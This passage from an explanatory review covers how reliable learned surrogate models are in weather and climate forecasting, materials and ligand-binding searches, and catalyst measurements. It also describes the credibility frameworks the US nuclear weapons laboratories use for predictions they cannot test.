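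This is good evidence that the best learned ensembles now forecast record heat at least as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 2022. It covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out problems with extrapolation. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

The newer models have improved less evenly on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 (FGN in the paper) predicted location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare. But it still underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its ensemble did not match its errors. Most of these storms probably resembled some in the training data, so the study doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues.

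### Why extremes come out too weak

The best-supported explanation is that the training data contain too few strong events, or none. Sun and colleagues changed only which storms were in the data, and their control shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the result. But they tested only one fairly old model on one kind of event. Zhang and colleagues mention a partial counterexample in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar events had happened elsewhere.

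Another explanation is that developers train many networks to minimise squared error, which rewards averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of 40 degrees tomorrow and a 70 percent chance of 34. A network trained this way would ideally predict the average, 35.8, because that minimises the expected squared error. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, which may be 40. Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues were therefore comparing two different kinds of forecast.

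Averaging explains why such networks predict too few records, but it explains their larger errors on record days less convincingly. On the days that reach 40, the averaged forecast is off by 4.2 degrees, while a run that picks 40 or 34 at random with the same odds has a root-mean-square error of 5.0. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as its finer resolution or a tendency to run warm. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80 percent of the time, whereas a run picked at random would be hotter about half the time.

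NOAA's *Change Log* reports that a training objective designed to avoid this averaging, together with new weights for different levels of the atmosphere, made its learned model as good as the physics-based one at forecasting hurricane intensity. NOAA made both changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Averaging can't be the whole problem, because the models that Chalumeau and colleagues tested learn to produce a range of outcomes and still make peak winds too weak.

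The training data may be partly responsible for that. ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in cyclones, and the surrogates may be reproducing this error. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had further training on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but the storms they predict remain about as intense as ERA5's.

Many researchers also blame missing physics. Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet followed one physical rule, that the pressure pulling air towards the centre of a cyclone should roughly balance the forces pushing it outwards. FourCastNet broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the fully trained copies broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones. Since the fully trained copies forecast the storms much better, breaking this rule is probably not the main cause of the poorer forecasts. Other physical constraints might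 help more. Zhang and colleagues argue that HRES can extrapolate because it uses physical equations, which is plausible, but their comparison did not test it.

### Climates that nobody has observed

Weather forecasters can wait for a record to be broken and then check the forecast against what happened. Climate emulators are used to project a warmer world decades from now, so they can usually be compared only with another model.

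The US Department of Energy's climate model, E3SM, now has an emulator of both its atmosphere and its ocean. *A Fully Coupled AI Emulator of E3SMv3 Reproduces Its Statistics* (Reshel, 2026) reports that the emulator simulates about 1,100 years per day on one graphics processor, while E3SM simulates 28 years per day on 105 computing nodes. The researchers trained it on a 105-year run under pre-industrial conditions, which took E3SM about four days, and it reproduces the statistics of that climate. This makes it useful for studying natural variation over centuries, but doesn't show whether it can simulate global warming, because the pre-industrial run doesn't include any.

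In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) tested eight other atmospheric models under warming. They had developers train the models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and then simulate 1979 to 2024 from the observed sea temperatures. They asked developers to leave out carbon dioxide, because its steady rise could indicate the date and help a network memorise when particular events happened. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional one, although some warmed too slowly. Their predictions diverged when the developers ran them with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere.

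Nobody knows the right answer for such a world, but some answers are clearly wrong. Physics-based models consistently predict that land should warm more than the sea. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the eight models cooled much of the land instead.

They also measured the variance between five of the models in monthly land temperature. It was 0.73 in the training years, 0.69 in the held-out years of 2015 to 2024, and 1.42 with the sea 2 degrees warmer. Testing on the held-out years would not have revealed this increase. One model may account for much of it, since estimates of the warm-sea variance ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 when models were left out one at a time or the data were resampled. Under historical conditions, the physics-based models had larger biases than the learned ones, and their combined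 range of temperatures matched ERA5 less well.

In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) suggests why the networks respond strangely to warming. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network trained on real weather learns to rely on this persistence. If the ocean suddenly warms, the network keeps the air much as it was, whereas a physics-based model would heat it. Training on simulations with abrupt, almost random changes in sea temperature might teach the network what causes the air to warm. So far this idea rests on early workshop results.

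A method from MIT, described in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), applies similar reasoning to emissions. It starts with an arbitrary series of emissions and runs it through a very simple climate model. It then trains an emulator on the output, measures the emulator's errors on a set of target scenarios, and calculates how changing each year's emissions would change those errors. Finally, it adjusts the emissions and repeats the process, up to 1,000 times in the paper's illustrative case. The final emissions series looks nothing like a realistic future and has what Womack calls "high-frequency wiggles and oscillations" (quoted in WebWire, *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction*).

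An emulator trained on one such scenario was more accurate than one trained on six standard scenarios. In the standard scenarios, different pollutants tend to rise and fall together, so an emulator can't easily learn the effect of each one. In most of the scenarios that Womack and colleagues kept out of the optimisation, each pollutant stayed within the range of the training data and only the combination was new. The method therefore works largely by widening the training regime, which is probably better than relying on a network to extrapolate. It also worked on a climate model of intermediate complexity, but Womack and colleagues have not yet tried it on a full-scale one.

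*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) explains why learned models are harder to trust for climate than for weather forecasting. A climate model has to represent states of the Earth that nobody has measured directly, and learned models often don't contain the physical laws that would justify extrapolating to them. The paper's five recommendations call for comprehensive, standardised and independent evaluation, including evidence that a model behaves consistently with physics. One of its examples is an idealised storm, simple enough that researchers know how it should develop.

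Henn and colleagues did part of this by using a common experiment and public data. Several of the model developers helped write the evaluation, so it was not fully independent. But the public data allowed Landsberg and colleagues, whose university had not submitted a model, to find problems with variability and extremes that the first evaluation had not focused on.

### What an operating record can support

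Forecasters can use a record like ECMWF's to establish how accurate a model is in ordinary conditions, with hardly any theory. If a model gives 90 percent intervals for the temperature at one station, they can measure the intervals' coverage to within about 3 percentage points from a year of daily forecasts, or somewhat less precisely because neighbouring days have similar weather. The conformal and ensemble intervals described earlier need assumptions about new cases, but here forecasters can check the coverage directly. They can also use the record to detect slow changes. For example, ECMWF's advisory committee noted a small decline in the skill of AIFS and similar models over the 12 months to October 2025.

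The record grows slowly for rare events. Sun and colleagues found only 20 cyclones below their threshold in six years. A model that forecast all 20 well could still fail on up to 14 percent of such storms, at 95 percent confidence, even if the climate did not change. A record also applies only to the system and inputs that produced it, as the May 2026 upgrade showed.

Most other researchers who use surrogates can compare predictions with outcomes much less often than weather forecasters can. A forecast of Humboldt Glacier's mass in 2100 can be checked only once, long after anyone could use the result to correct the model. Engineers designing a new reactor may get only a few expensive experiments. They are also deliberately moving away from past conditions, whereas tomorrow's weather usually resembles weather in the model's training data.

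Weather stations measure the temperature whatever the forecast was, so forecasters find out about the heatwaves their models missed as well as the false alarms. A laboratory that tests only the candidates its surrogate recommends will learn how many of those fail, but not how many good ones the surrogate rejected, however quickly it runs the experiments.

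## Errors that appear when surrogates guide a search for new materials and molecules

A laboratory that uses a surrogate to decide what to make depends on the predictions for a few unusual candidates. The surrogate may be accurate on average over a long list of alloys or molecules, but an optimiser picks only those with the highest predictions. Some of these are good, and some are picked because their predictions are too high. The chosen candidates therefore tend to turn out worse than predicted, even if the surrogate has no overall bias.

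### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that n candidates are all equally good, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Ranking the candidates then only ranks the errors. If Φ(t) is the probability that one error is below tσ, the probability that all of them are is Φ(t)ⁿ. The average size of the largest error follows from this:

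$$\text{average overrating of the winner} = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\; n\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{n-1}\,dt$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. This comes to about 2.5σ for 100 candidates, 3.2σ for 1,000 and 4.9σ for a million. The middle figure makes sense because an error above 3.1σ turns up about once in 1,000 draws.

For example, if every alloy has a strength of 500 megapascals and the surrogate has a standard error of 10, the highest predicted strength will be about 532 in a search of 1,000 alloys and about 549 in a search of a million. A faster surrogate makes this overestimate worse because the user can search more alloys.

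Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If the alloys' true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the winner among 1,000 has a predicted strength of about 546 and a true strength of about 523. Half of its apparent advantage over the average alloy is error, but it is still much stronger than average. Surrogates also tend to make similar errors on similar candidates, so a million close variants count as far fewer independent draws. But if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the surrogate will overrate the winner by more.

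The search also tends to favor candidates unlike the training data, because the surrogate's errors are largest for them. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good alloys, the predictions had a standard error of 10. If 10 of those alloys are unlike the training data and their predictions have a standard error of 30 instead, one of those 10 will be ranked first about three times out of four.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, such as two standard deviations, from each prediction. The best familiar alloy then scores about 532 − 20 = 512 and the best unfamiliar one about 546 − 60 = 486, so the search usually picks a familiar alloy. This works only if the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is larger for the unfamiliar alloys. If it is 10 for every alloy, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. The deep ensemble in the one-input test by Nguyen and colleagues would probably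 have been good enough. Its estimated uncertainty was much too small, but it rose and fell with the error, so a developer could compensate by increasing the penalty. But a large penalty keeps the search close to what people already know.

Another remedy is to recheck the top-ranked candidates with the solver. This works well in a search because the user needs accurate values only for the few candidates that will be made. A solver that can run 720 cases a day can recheck the top 700 of eight million predictions in a day. Developers can then add the results to the training data and search again. Each round corrects the surrogate where it was too optimistic, and they can stop when its predictions for the top candidates agree with the solver.

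None of this removes the solver's own errors. Even if a surrogate copied its solver perfectly, the search would still favour the candidates that the solver overrates.

### Potentials that lead their own simulations astray

Much of the search for new materials relies on interatomic potentials, which calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Learned potentials are surrogates for density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. "Universal" potentials cover many chemical elements with a single network.

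A simulation moves atoms along the predicted forces, towards arrangements with low predicted energy. If the potential wrongly gives an impossible arrangement a low energy, the simulation tends to move towards it. This is also a selection effect, even though the simulation doesn't choose from a list of candidates.

Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, tested five universal potentials near and far from familiar structures. For the near tests, they slightly squeezed and stretched known crystals and checked the predicted volume and stiffness. For the far tests, they used minima hopping, a search method that repeatedly disturbs the atoms and lets them settle into a new arrangement. Most of the potentials gave accurate volumes for transition metals such as iron, but there were significant gaps in performance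 for the groups that include sodium and calcium. Accuracy on one part of the periodic table is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Retraining a potential does not always help, because the new training data may come from simulations run with that same potential. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of the universal potential MACE-MP-0b on a mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved lithium and cobalt, a liquid completely different from the potential's training data. The researchers simulated the liquid with the potential, then used the atomic arrangements from that simulation to retrain it. The simulation had consistently made oxygen–hydrogen bonds too flexible. A new simulation with the retrained potential reached arrangements that the first had never visited and produced chemical reactions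 that do not happen.

Running the first simulation for longer only led to overfitting. The researchers had to repeat the cycle, collecting new arrangements from each retrained version of the model. The same remedy applies to an ordinary search.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Errors in the solver's energies can cause databases of predicted crystals to list unstable compounds as stable. A database lists a compound as stable if its DFT energy is lower than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. An unstable compound can therefore also be listed as stable if a strong competitor is missing from the database.

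In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a set of up to 2.2 million crystals that it predicted to be stable. Its networks proposed and filtered candidates, DFT checked those that remained, and the results went into the next round of training. At the same time, a group at Berkeley working with DeepMind presented the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software checks whether the intended compound has formed and adjusts the recipe if it hasn't. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

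Outside chemists objected almost immediately. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each claimed success and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Much of the dispute concerns disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium share the same sites at random. Such disorder is common but hard to calculate, so the predictions gave each element its own sites. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed new compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. Most of the others were also misidentified, and a few were correctly identified but already known.

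X-rays can often distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one because the ordered one may produce extra peaks, but these can be too faint to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged the A-Lab's automated analysis unreliable. They also argued that before accepting a good match with the target, a chemist should check whether known materials explain the pattern equally well. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that many of the X-ray patterns from supposedly different products were identical.

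Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with more data. He conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, after reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and classed four as inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

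The correction mostly settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree about what the robots made, partly because they use different definitions. The corrected count of 36 out of 57 includes partially disordered versions of the targets, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The reanalysis was peer-reviewed, so it is reasonable evidence that the A-Lab usually made something close to its targets, which is a useful achievement in automation but not the discovery of 41 materials.

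According to The Stack, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found "scant evidence" of novel, credible and useful compounds among GNoME's computed crystals, and noted that many entries assume an ordering of metal atoms that is unlikely in reality. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that their criticism concerns these computed crystals, not the A-Lab's experiments.

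#### A stricter test

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, then compared each product's X-ray pattern with ordered, disordered and already known alternatives.

| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered compound with the intended composition | 8 |
| A solid in which elements shared sites | 11 |
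| Several phases, none of them the target | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Of the eight ordered compounds, three were entirely new, three were already known, and two were in between. For one of those two, a 1974 paper had listed the composition without a structure. In three of the 11 cases of shared sites, the X-rays could not rule out the ordered target.

The count might have been higher with other methods. An arc-melted sample cools quickly, which can freeze in disorder, although two disordered samples remained disordered after a week at 1,000 degrees Celsius. Rechecking the targets with DFT would hardly have helped, since the databases already consisted of DFT results. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

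Learned models helped catch some of these failures. One network, trained on known compounds, estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave 14 of the targets a probability above 50 percent, and none of those formed as predicted. The researchers also used a universal potential, MatterSim, to check whether each predicted crystal would hold its shape when its atoms vibrated. For eight targets, every structure listed as stable in the databases failed this check, and none of the eight formed. This second result is only suggestive, because just eight of the 34 targets succeeded, and eight targets picked at random would all be failures about 9 percent of the time.

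The researchers then combined three conditions: a probability of disorder below 20 percent, stability in the OQMD database, and passing the vibration check. Eleven targets met all three, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. However, the researchers chose this combination after seeing the results, and one of the successes lies right at the 20 percent limit. Choosing the filter that best separates 34 known outcomes is itself a search, so the filter will probably perform worse on new targets.

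Other attempts have had mixed results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and another by Narayan and colleagues in which none of 15 did. Gautier and colleagues kept to a single, well-understood chemical family and chose compounds with a large margin of stability. Six of their products were at least 130 millielectronvolts per atom more stable than the alternatives, about five times the typical margin among the eight compounds that formed in the newer study.

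A rough calculation suggests why such a margin would help. If DFT's errors had a standard deviation of 30 in the same units, DFT would overstate the stability of the most overrated of the 400 unreported compounds in that family by about 90. A margin of 130 would exceed that error, but a margin of 26 could easily be due to error alone. Chemists' familiarity with the family may have mattered just as much.

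### Binding sites that no longer work

Drug designers often search for small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a protein. "Co-folding" models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Developers train these surrogates mainly on measured structures, so they don't inherit a solver's errors. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the measured position, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method.

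Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such scores reflect chemistry by deliberately disrupting the proteins, an approach similar to the mirror test for flow surrogates. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. They also ran physics-based simulations of ATP entering and leaving the binding site.

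| Binding site | Probability that ATP is bound, from simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All roughly correct |
| Side chains removed | 42% | ATP in about the same position |
| Filled with bulky amino acids | 0% | Still drawn to the site; two models left ATP entirely inside |
| Replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP still in the site |

In the simulations, ATP could still bind after the first change, so that change is not a fair test. The other two changes are much stronger evidence because they left the site with no room or with the wrong chemistry, and some predictions placed atoms on top of each other.

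CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four models also kept the ligand in place in MEK1, a second protein that was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78 percent were correct for the original proteins. For the altered proteins, 42 to 52 percent still had the ligand in its old position.

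They suggest this happens because the models rely heavily on related proteins from a database. Changing a few amino acids retrieves the same relatives, so the models receive almost the same input as before.

Changing the ligand had more varied effects. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged part with positively charged groups, which the site should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand only partly out, and the other two models hardly moved it. In another test, the researchers added bulky methyl groups to a sugar one by one. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the site after the first methyl group, which they count in its favour. In their own simulations, however, the sugar was still bound 81 percent of the time after the first group and only 6 percent after the second. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the sugar out too early, while the other models did so too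 late.

Designers now use such predictors to rank proteins that other networks generate. A design that resembles a known protein overall but has an unworkable binding site could get a high score. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) reports that scores derived from predicted structures often rank failed designs highly. It also cites a test in which reversing the charges in a binding site neither changed where the model placed the ATP nor substantially reduced its confidence.

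The four models that Masters and colleagues tested all date from 2024. The 2026 paper still describes co-folding models as interpolating within their training data, but it does not repeat the sabotage tests on newer models, so it remains unclear whether newer models do better. For now, a designer can make a few such changes to any promising candidate and see whether the prediction changes too. Masters and colleagues also recommend checking important predictions with physics-based simulations or experiments.

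### The measurements vary too

Experiments are the final check on a search and often supply the training data for the next round, but they have errors too. In a study led by SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, four laboratories tested the same rhodium catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, following a procedure agreed in advance. Zandonella (2026) reports in *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* that the laboratories still got different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product.

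One of the largest causes of the differences between the four laboratories' results was how hard the researchers had shaken or stirred the mixture. The quantities are tiny. In a related experiment, reported in *The ever-evolving active site*, Barber, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed between 1 and 20 milligrams of catalyst with about 500 milligrams of silica, and they specified 15 seconds on a mechanical shaker. After the four laboratories had standardised such details further, their results became more consistent. Robert Rioux, a co-author, said in Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) that the four-laboratory study was the first of its kind for solid catalysts to quantify the uncertainty between laboratories.

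Repeating a measurement in the same laboratory does not reveal this kind of error. Suppose each laboratory's results are shifted by a fixed amount, that these shifts have a standard deviation of 6 percent across laboratories, and that repeated measurements within one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 percent. Averaging 100 repeats in one laboratory reduces the random error to 0.2 percent but leaves the shift unchanged. Averaging over four laboratories would reduce the typical shift to 3 percent.

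A surrogate trained on pooled data may learn these shifts as if they were chemical effects. For example, if one laboratory's measurements are too high and it happens to test most of the nickel-containing catalysts, the search will favour nickel. The best of 1,000 measured catalysts will also be overrated, for the same reason as the best of 1,000 predictions, so it makes sense to measure it again, preferably in another laboratory.

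Collecting all the data in one place avoids some of these problems. *Importance of consistent and well-dispersed catalyst datasets for machine learning* (2026) used measurements that a single researcher made with the same equipment under the same conditions, for a reaction that turns methane into larger molecules. Even a relatively small dataset with a simple description of each catalyst let a model learn how composition affects performance. If that researcher's readings were all 6 percent too high, the ranking of the catalysts would still be right, but an engineer who designed a reactor from the numbers would get less product than expected.

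## How the US nuclear weapons laboratories judge predictions they cannot test

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have had no way to test their predictions of how a whole weapon would perform since explosive testing ended in 1992. According to the National Academies, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must still write to the Secretary of Energy every year to say whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether nuclear testing needs to resume.

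Much of the evidence behind those letters is secret, but the laboratories have published their methods for weighing it. Sandia has adapted some of these methods to machine-learning models, and Livermore has used a surrogate to forecast a fusion experiment whose result then became public.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

In 2001 the three laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing weapons without testing them, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO.

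Analysts divide a weapon's operation into critical stages and choose quantities that must stay above or below a threshold. The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate of a quantity and its threshold, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. The analysts then look at the ratio M/U.

Take an ordinary electrical device that needs at least 100 volts to work. A solver predicts that it will get 110, so M is 10. If the prediction is uncertain by 4 volts and the requirement by 3, and the two errors are independent, then

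$$U = \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5, \qquad \frac{M}{U} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

A ratio below 1 means the uncertainty is larger than the margin. Engineers can raise the ratio by redesigning the device to produce more volts or by running experiments that reduce the uncertainty, and the calculation helps them decide which is the better use of money.

The ratio means little until everyone agrees on how to define U. If the 4 and the 3 are standard deviations and the errors are normally distributed, a ratio of 2 leaves a 2.3 percent chance that the device gets too little voltage. If they are the half-widths of 95 percent intervals, which are about two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.003 percent. A cautious analyst who adds the two uncertainties gets a U of 7 and a ratio of 1.4.

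If the 110 volts came from a surrogate that typically differs from its solver by 5 volts, U rises to about 7.1 and the ratio again falls to 1.4. An error that nobody has estimated does not change the ratio, even if it reduces the real margin from 10 volts to 2. Analysts can use QMU to organise the uncertainties they know about, but they need other methods to find the rest.

In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to review QMU. Congress later asked the National Academies how the laboratories were using QMU, whether their uses differed, and whether the method could support a proposed new warhead and make a return to underground testing less likely. QMU is harder to apply to a new warhead because old test records describe other designs.

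The National Academies called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". But they found that in the 2007 annual assessment, the laboratories had explicitly applied it to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be most important. In the electrical example, this would be like calculating the voltage margin without checking whether the device overheats. The choice of measure is also a judgement, and the ratio does not include the uncertainty in that judgement.

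The laboratories were already extending the method, and the reviewers expected them to use it more in 2008. Six years after the laboratories adopted it, Sandia was still working on how to define the method, which is not surprising given how much depends on the meaning of U. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) concentrated on information from computer simulation. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) presented the conceptual framework that Sandia was using to define QMU for its own work.

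### Scoring the evidence behind a simulation

A ratio of 2 could come from a carefully tested solver or from one that nobody has checked. William Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007 to describe that difference. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's six elements, which are shown below with questions that paraphrase what an assessor wants to find out.

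| Element | What the assessor wants to know |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much detail of the real object did the modellers leave out? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How well do the equations represent the physics, and how much do they rely on fitting? |
| Code verification | What shows that the program solves its equations correctly? |
| Solution verification | How large is the numerical error in this particular calculation? |
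| Model validation | How well do predictions match experiments, and how closely do those experiments resemble the intended use? |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Which uncertain inputs matter most, and how far could they move the answer? |

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0 there is little evidence beyond the modeller's own judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 requires a more formal one with some peer review, and at level 3 independent reviewers have examined nearly all of the evidence. An early exploratory study might need only level 0, while certifying a weapon mainly on the basis of simulation would call for level 3.

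For a given context of use, the people who will rely on the simulation first agree on the level they need for each element. Assessors then compare the evidence with the written description of each level, and the gaps become a list of work to do. Suppose a model of a metal part needs level 2 for every element and scores 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0, in the order of the table. Its average is 2 even though nobody has estimated its uncertainty, so the separate scores are much more useful than the average.

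Assessors may disagree on the scores. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, object that the model defines its levels in descriptive statements, which can be obscure and suggest inconsistent criteria. They also point out that the model does not explicitly cover data quality, or whether data from a small test facility apply to a full-sized system. Two assessors could therefore reach different levels from the same experiments if only one of them considered scale.

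A manager who sees only the scores could also easily mistake a high score for high accuracy. Suppose reviewers have studied a solver thoroughly and found it to be 20 percent off, while a new program is 3 percent off but has no documentation. The solver deserves the higher scores despite its larger error. It may also be the safer choice, because an engineer can allow for a known error of 20 percent, whereas nobody yet knows that the new program's error is only 3 percent.

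Lin and Dinh instead assign probabilities to the levels, combine the evidence in a network of conditional probabilities, and calculate the expected financial loss from relying on the simulation. They tried this on a simulation of floodwater hitting structures at a nuclear plant. The method improves on the original by making the judgements explicit, but experts still supply many of the probabilities, and the example uses invented losses. Lin and Dinh acknowledge criticism that their way of turning the assessment into an error distribution is arbitrary.

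Barbedienne and colleagues compared five approaches to credibility, including Sandia's, and concluded that such frameworks rely largely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways to check it independently. This matters most when a supplier delivers a model without its test data. They add that a chain of individually credible models may not be credible as a whole, because errors that are acceptable in each model can build up. If each of four models in a chain multiplies its input by a factor that is 5 percent too high, the final result is about 22 percent too high.

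### When the model is a network

Because a learned model depends so heavily on its data, Sandia wants evidence about the data before anything else. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes an adapted process with six parts:

- **Data representation:** whether the data are representative enough for training, testing and validation
- **Domain awareness:** which physical phenomena the model has to preserve, and whether it does
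- **Code correctness:** whether the developers can assure the quality of the software
- **Explainability:** whether the people who use the results can understand how the model reached them
- **Validation:** whether predictions agree with "ground truth" data that the developers kept out of training
- **Uncertainty quantification:** which sources of uncertainty the developers can reduce and which they cannot

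This list omits solution verification, one of the six elements of the maturity model. The omission makes sense because networks have no grid to refine, but nothing on the list replaces solution verification. An explanation may help an engineer notice that a network relies on the wrong input, but it does not estimate the error in a new prediction.

Validating a surrogate is worth little if the "ground truth" consists of solver runs. Sandia refined its process on examples from test and experimental data, where this problem is smaller.

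*Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, by Kirsch, Rider and Fathi of Texas A&M University and Sandia, applies a framework based on the maturity model to an actual surrogate. Their network predicts lift and drag on a standard wing section, the NACA 0012, from the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), the Reynolds number and the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. To get the training data, they started from conditions that NASA uses to validate turbulence models, widened the range considerably, and ran a commercial flow solver at points across it.

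Their evidence includes a datasheet documenting the training data, cross-validation to test how well the network reproduces the solver, and a comparison with experiments that follows the ASME method for separating model error from other errors. They estimated the uncertainty of both the solver and the network, so a user can see which one limits the prediction. They also compared how the network performs near the edges of the training regime and further inside, where a new case has neighbours on every side. Finally, they used regression to estimate the validation error and checked the estimate on points they had kept out of the training data.

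This is probably the most complete example of applying the older tradition to a surrogate. It is also a fairly easy case, with only three inputs, a fixed wing shape, and measurements for comparison. A designer trying new shapes would have far more inputs and often no measurements.

Sandia's work has since moved towards certification. According to the ASME (2026) symposium programme, Acquesta, Darling and Nichol of Sandia presented "Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning" in May 2026. Certification is more demanding than a maturity score because someone has to decide that the evidence is sufficient and take responsibility for that decision. In the same session, Myers, Matar and Goodenow of NASA presented work on using large language models to assess a simulation's credibility and its adherence to NASA's standards. This could save reviewers a lot of reading, but a language model that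 reads only the developers' own reports will be subject to the self-reporting problem that Barbedienne and colleagues describe.

### Choosing among candidate networks

All these assessments start with a finished network. By then the developer has chosen the number and width of its layers and much else, often by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best test score. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi, 2024) proposes a more systematic way to make these choices, called OPAL-surrogate. OPAL stands for Occam Plausibility Algorithm, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

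OPAL-surrogate compares Bayesian neural networks, which have probability distributions for their weights. For a network design M, weights θ and training data D, it calculates the evidence:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\; p(\theta \mid M)\; d\theta$$

The evidence for a design is the probability it assigns to the data before training, averaged over all the weights it might have. It automatically penalises unnecessary complexity. Suppose one design spreads its probability evenly over 10 possible datasets and another over 1,000. If both sets include the real dataset, the first design gives it a probability of 1 in 10 and the second 1 in 1,000, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of 100, even though both can fit the data. A design too simple to produce the real dataset would have lower evidence than either.

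The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the candidate designs from simple to complex, for example by their number of layers.
2. In the simplest group, find the design with the most evidence. The developers add layers one at a time, then remove weak connections for as long as this raises the evidence.
3. Leave out part of the data, retrain the network, and check whether its predictions for the missing part are within a set tolerance.
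4. If the network fails, move on to the next group. If every group fails, consider other designs.
5. If there is compute to spare, use the accepted network to choose new solver runs, and repeat.

Singh and colleagues call a network that passes "not invalid" rather than "valid" because later data might still show that it is wrong. They include the third step because a high plausibility does not guarantee a credible prediction.

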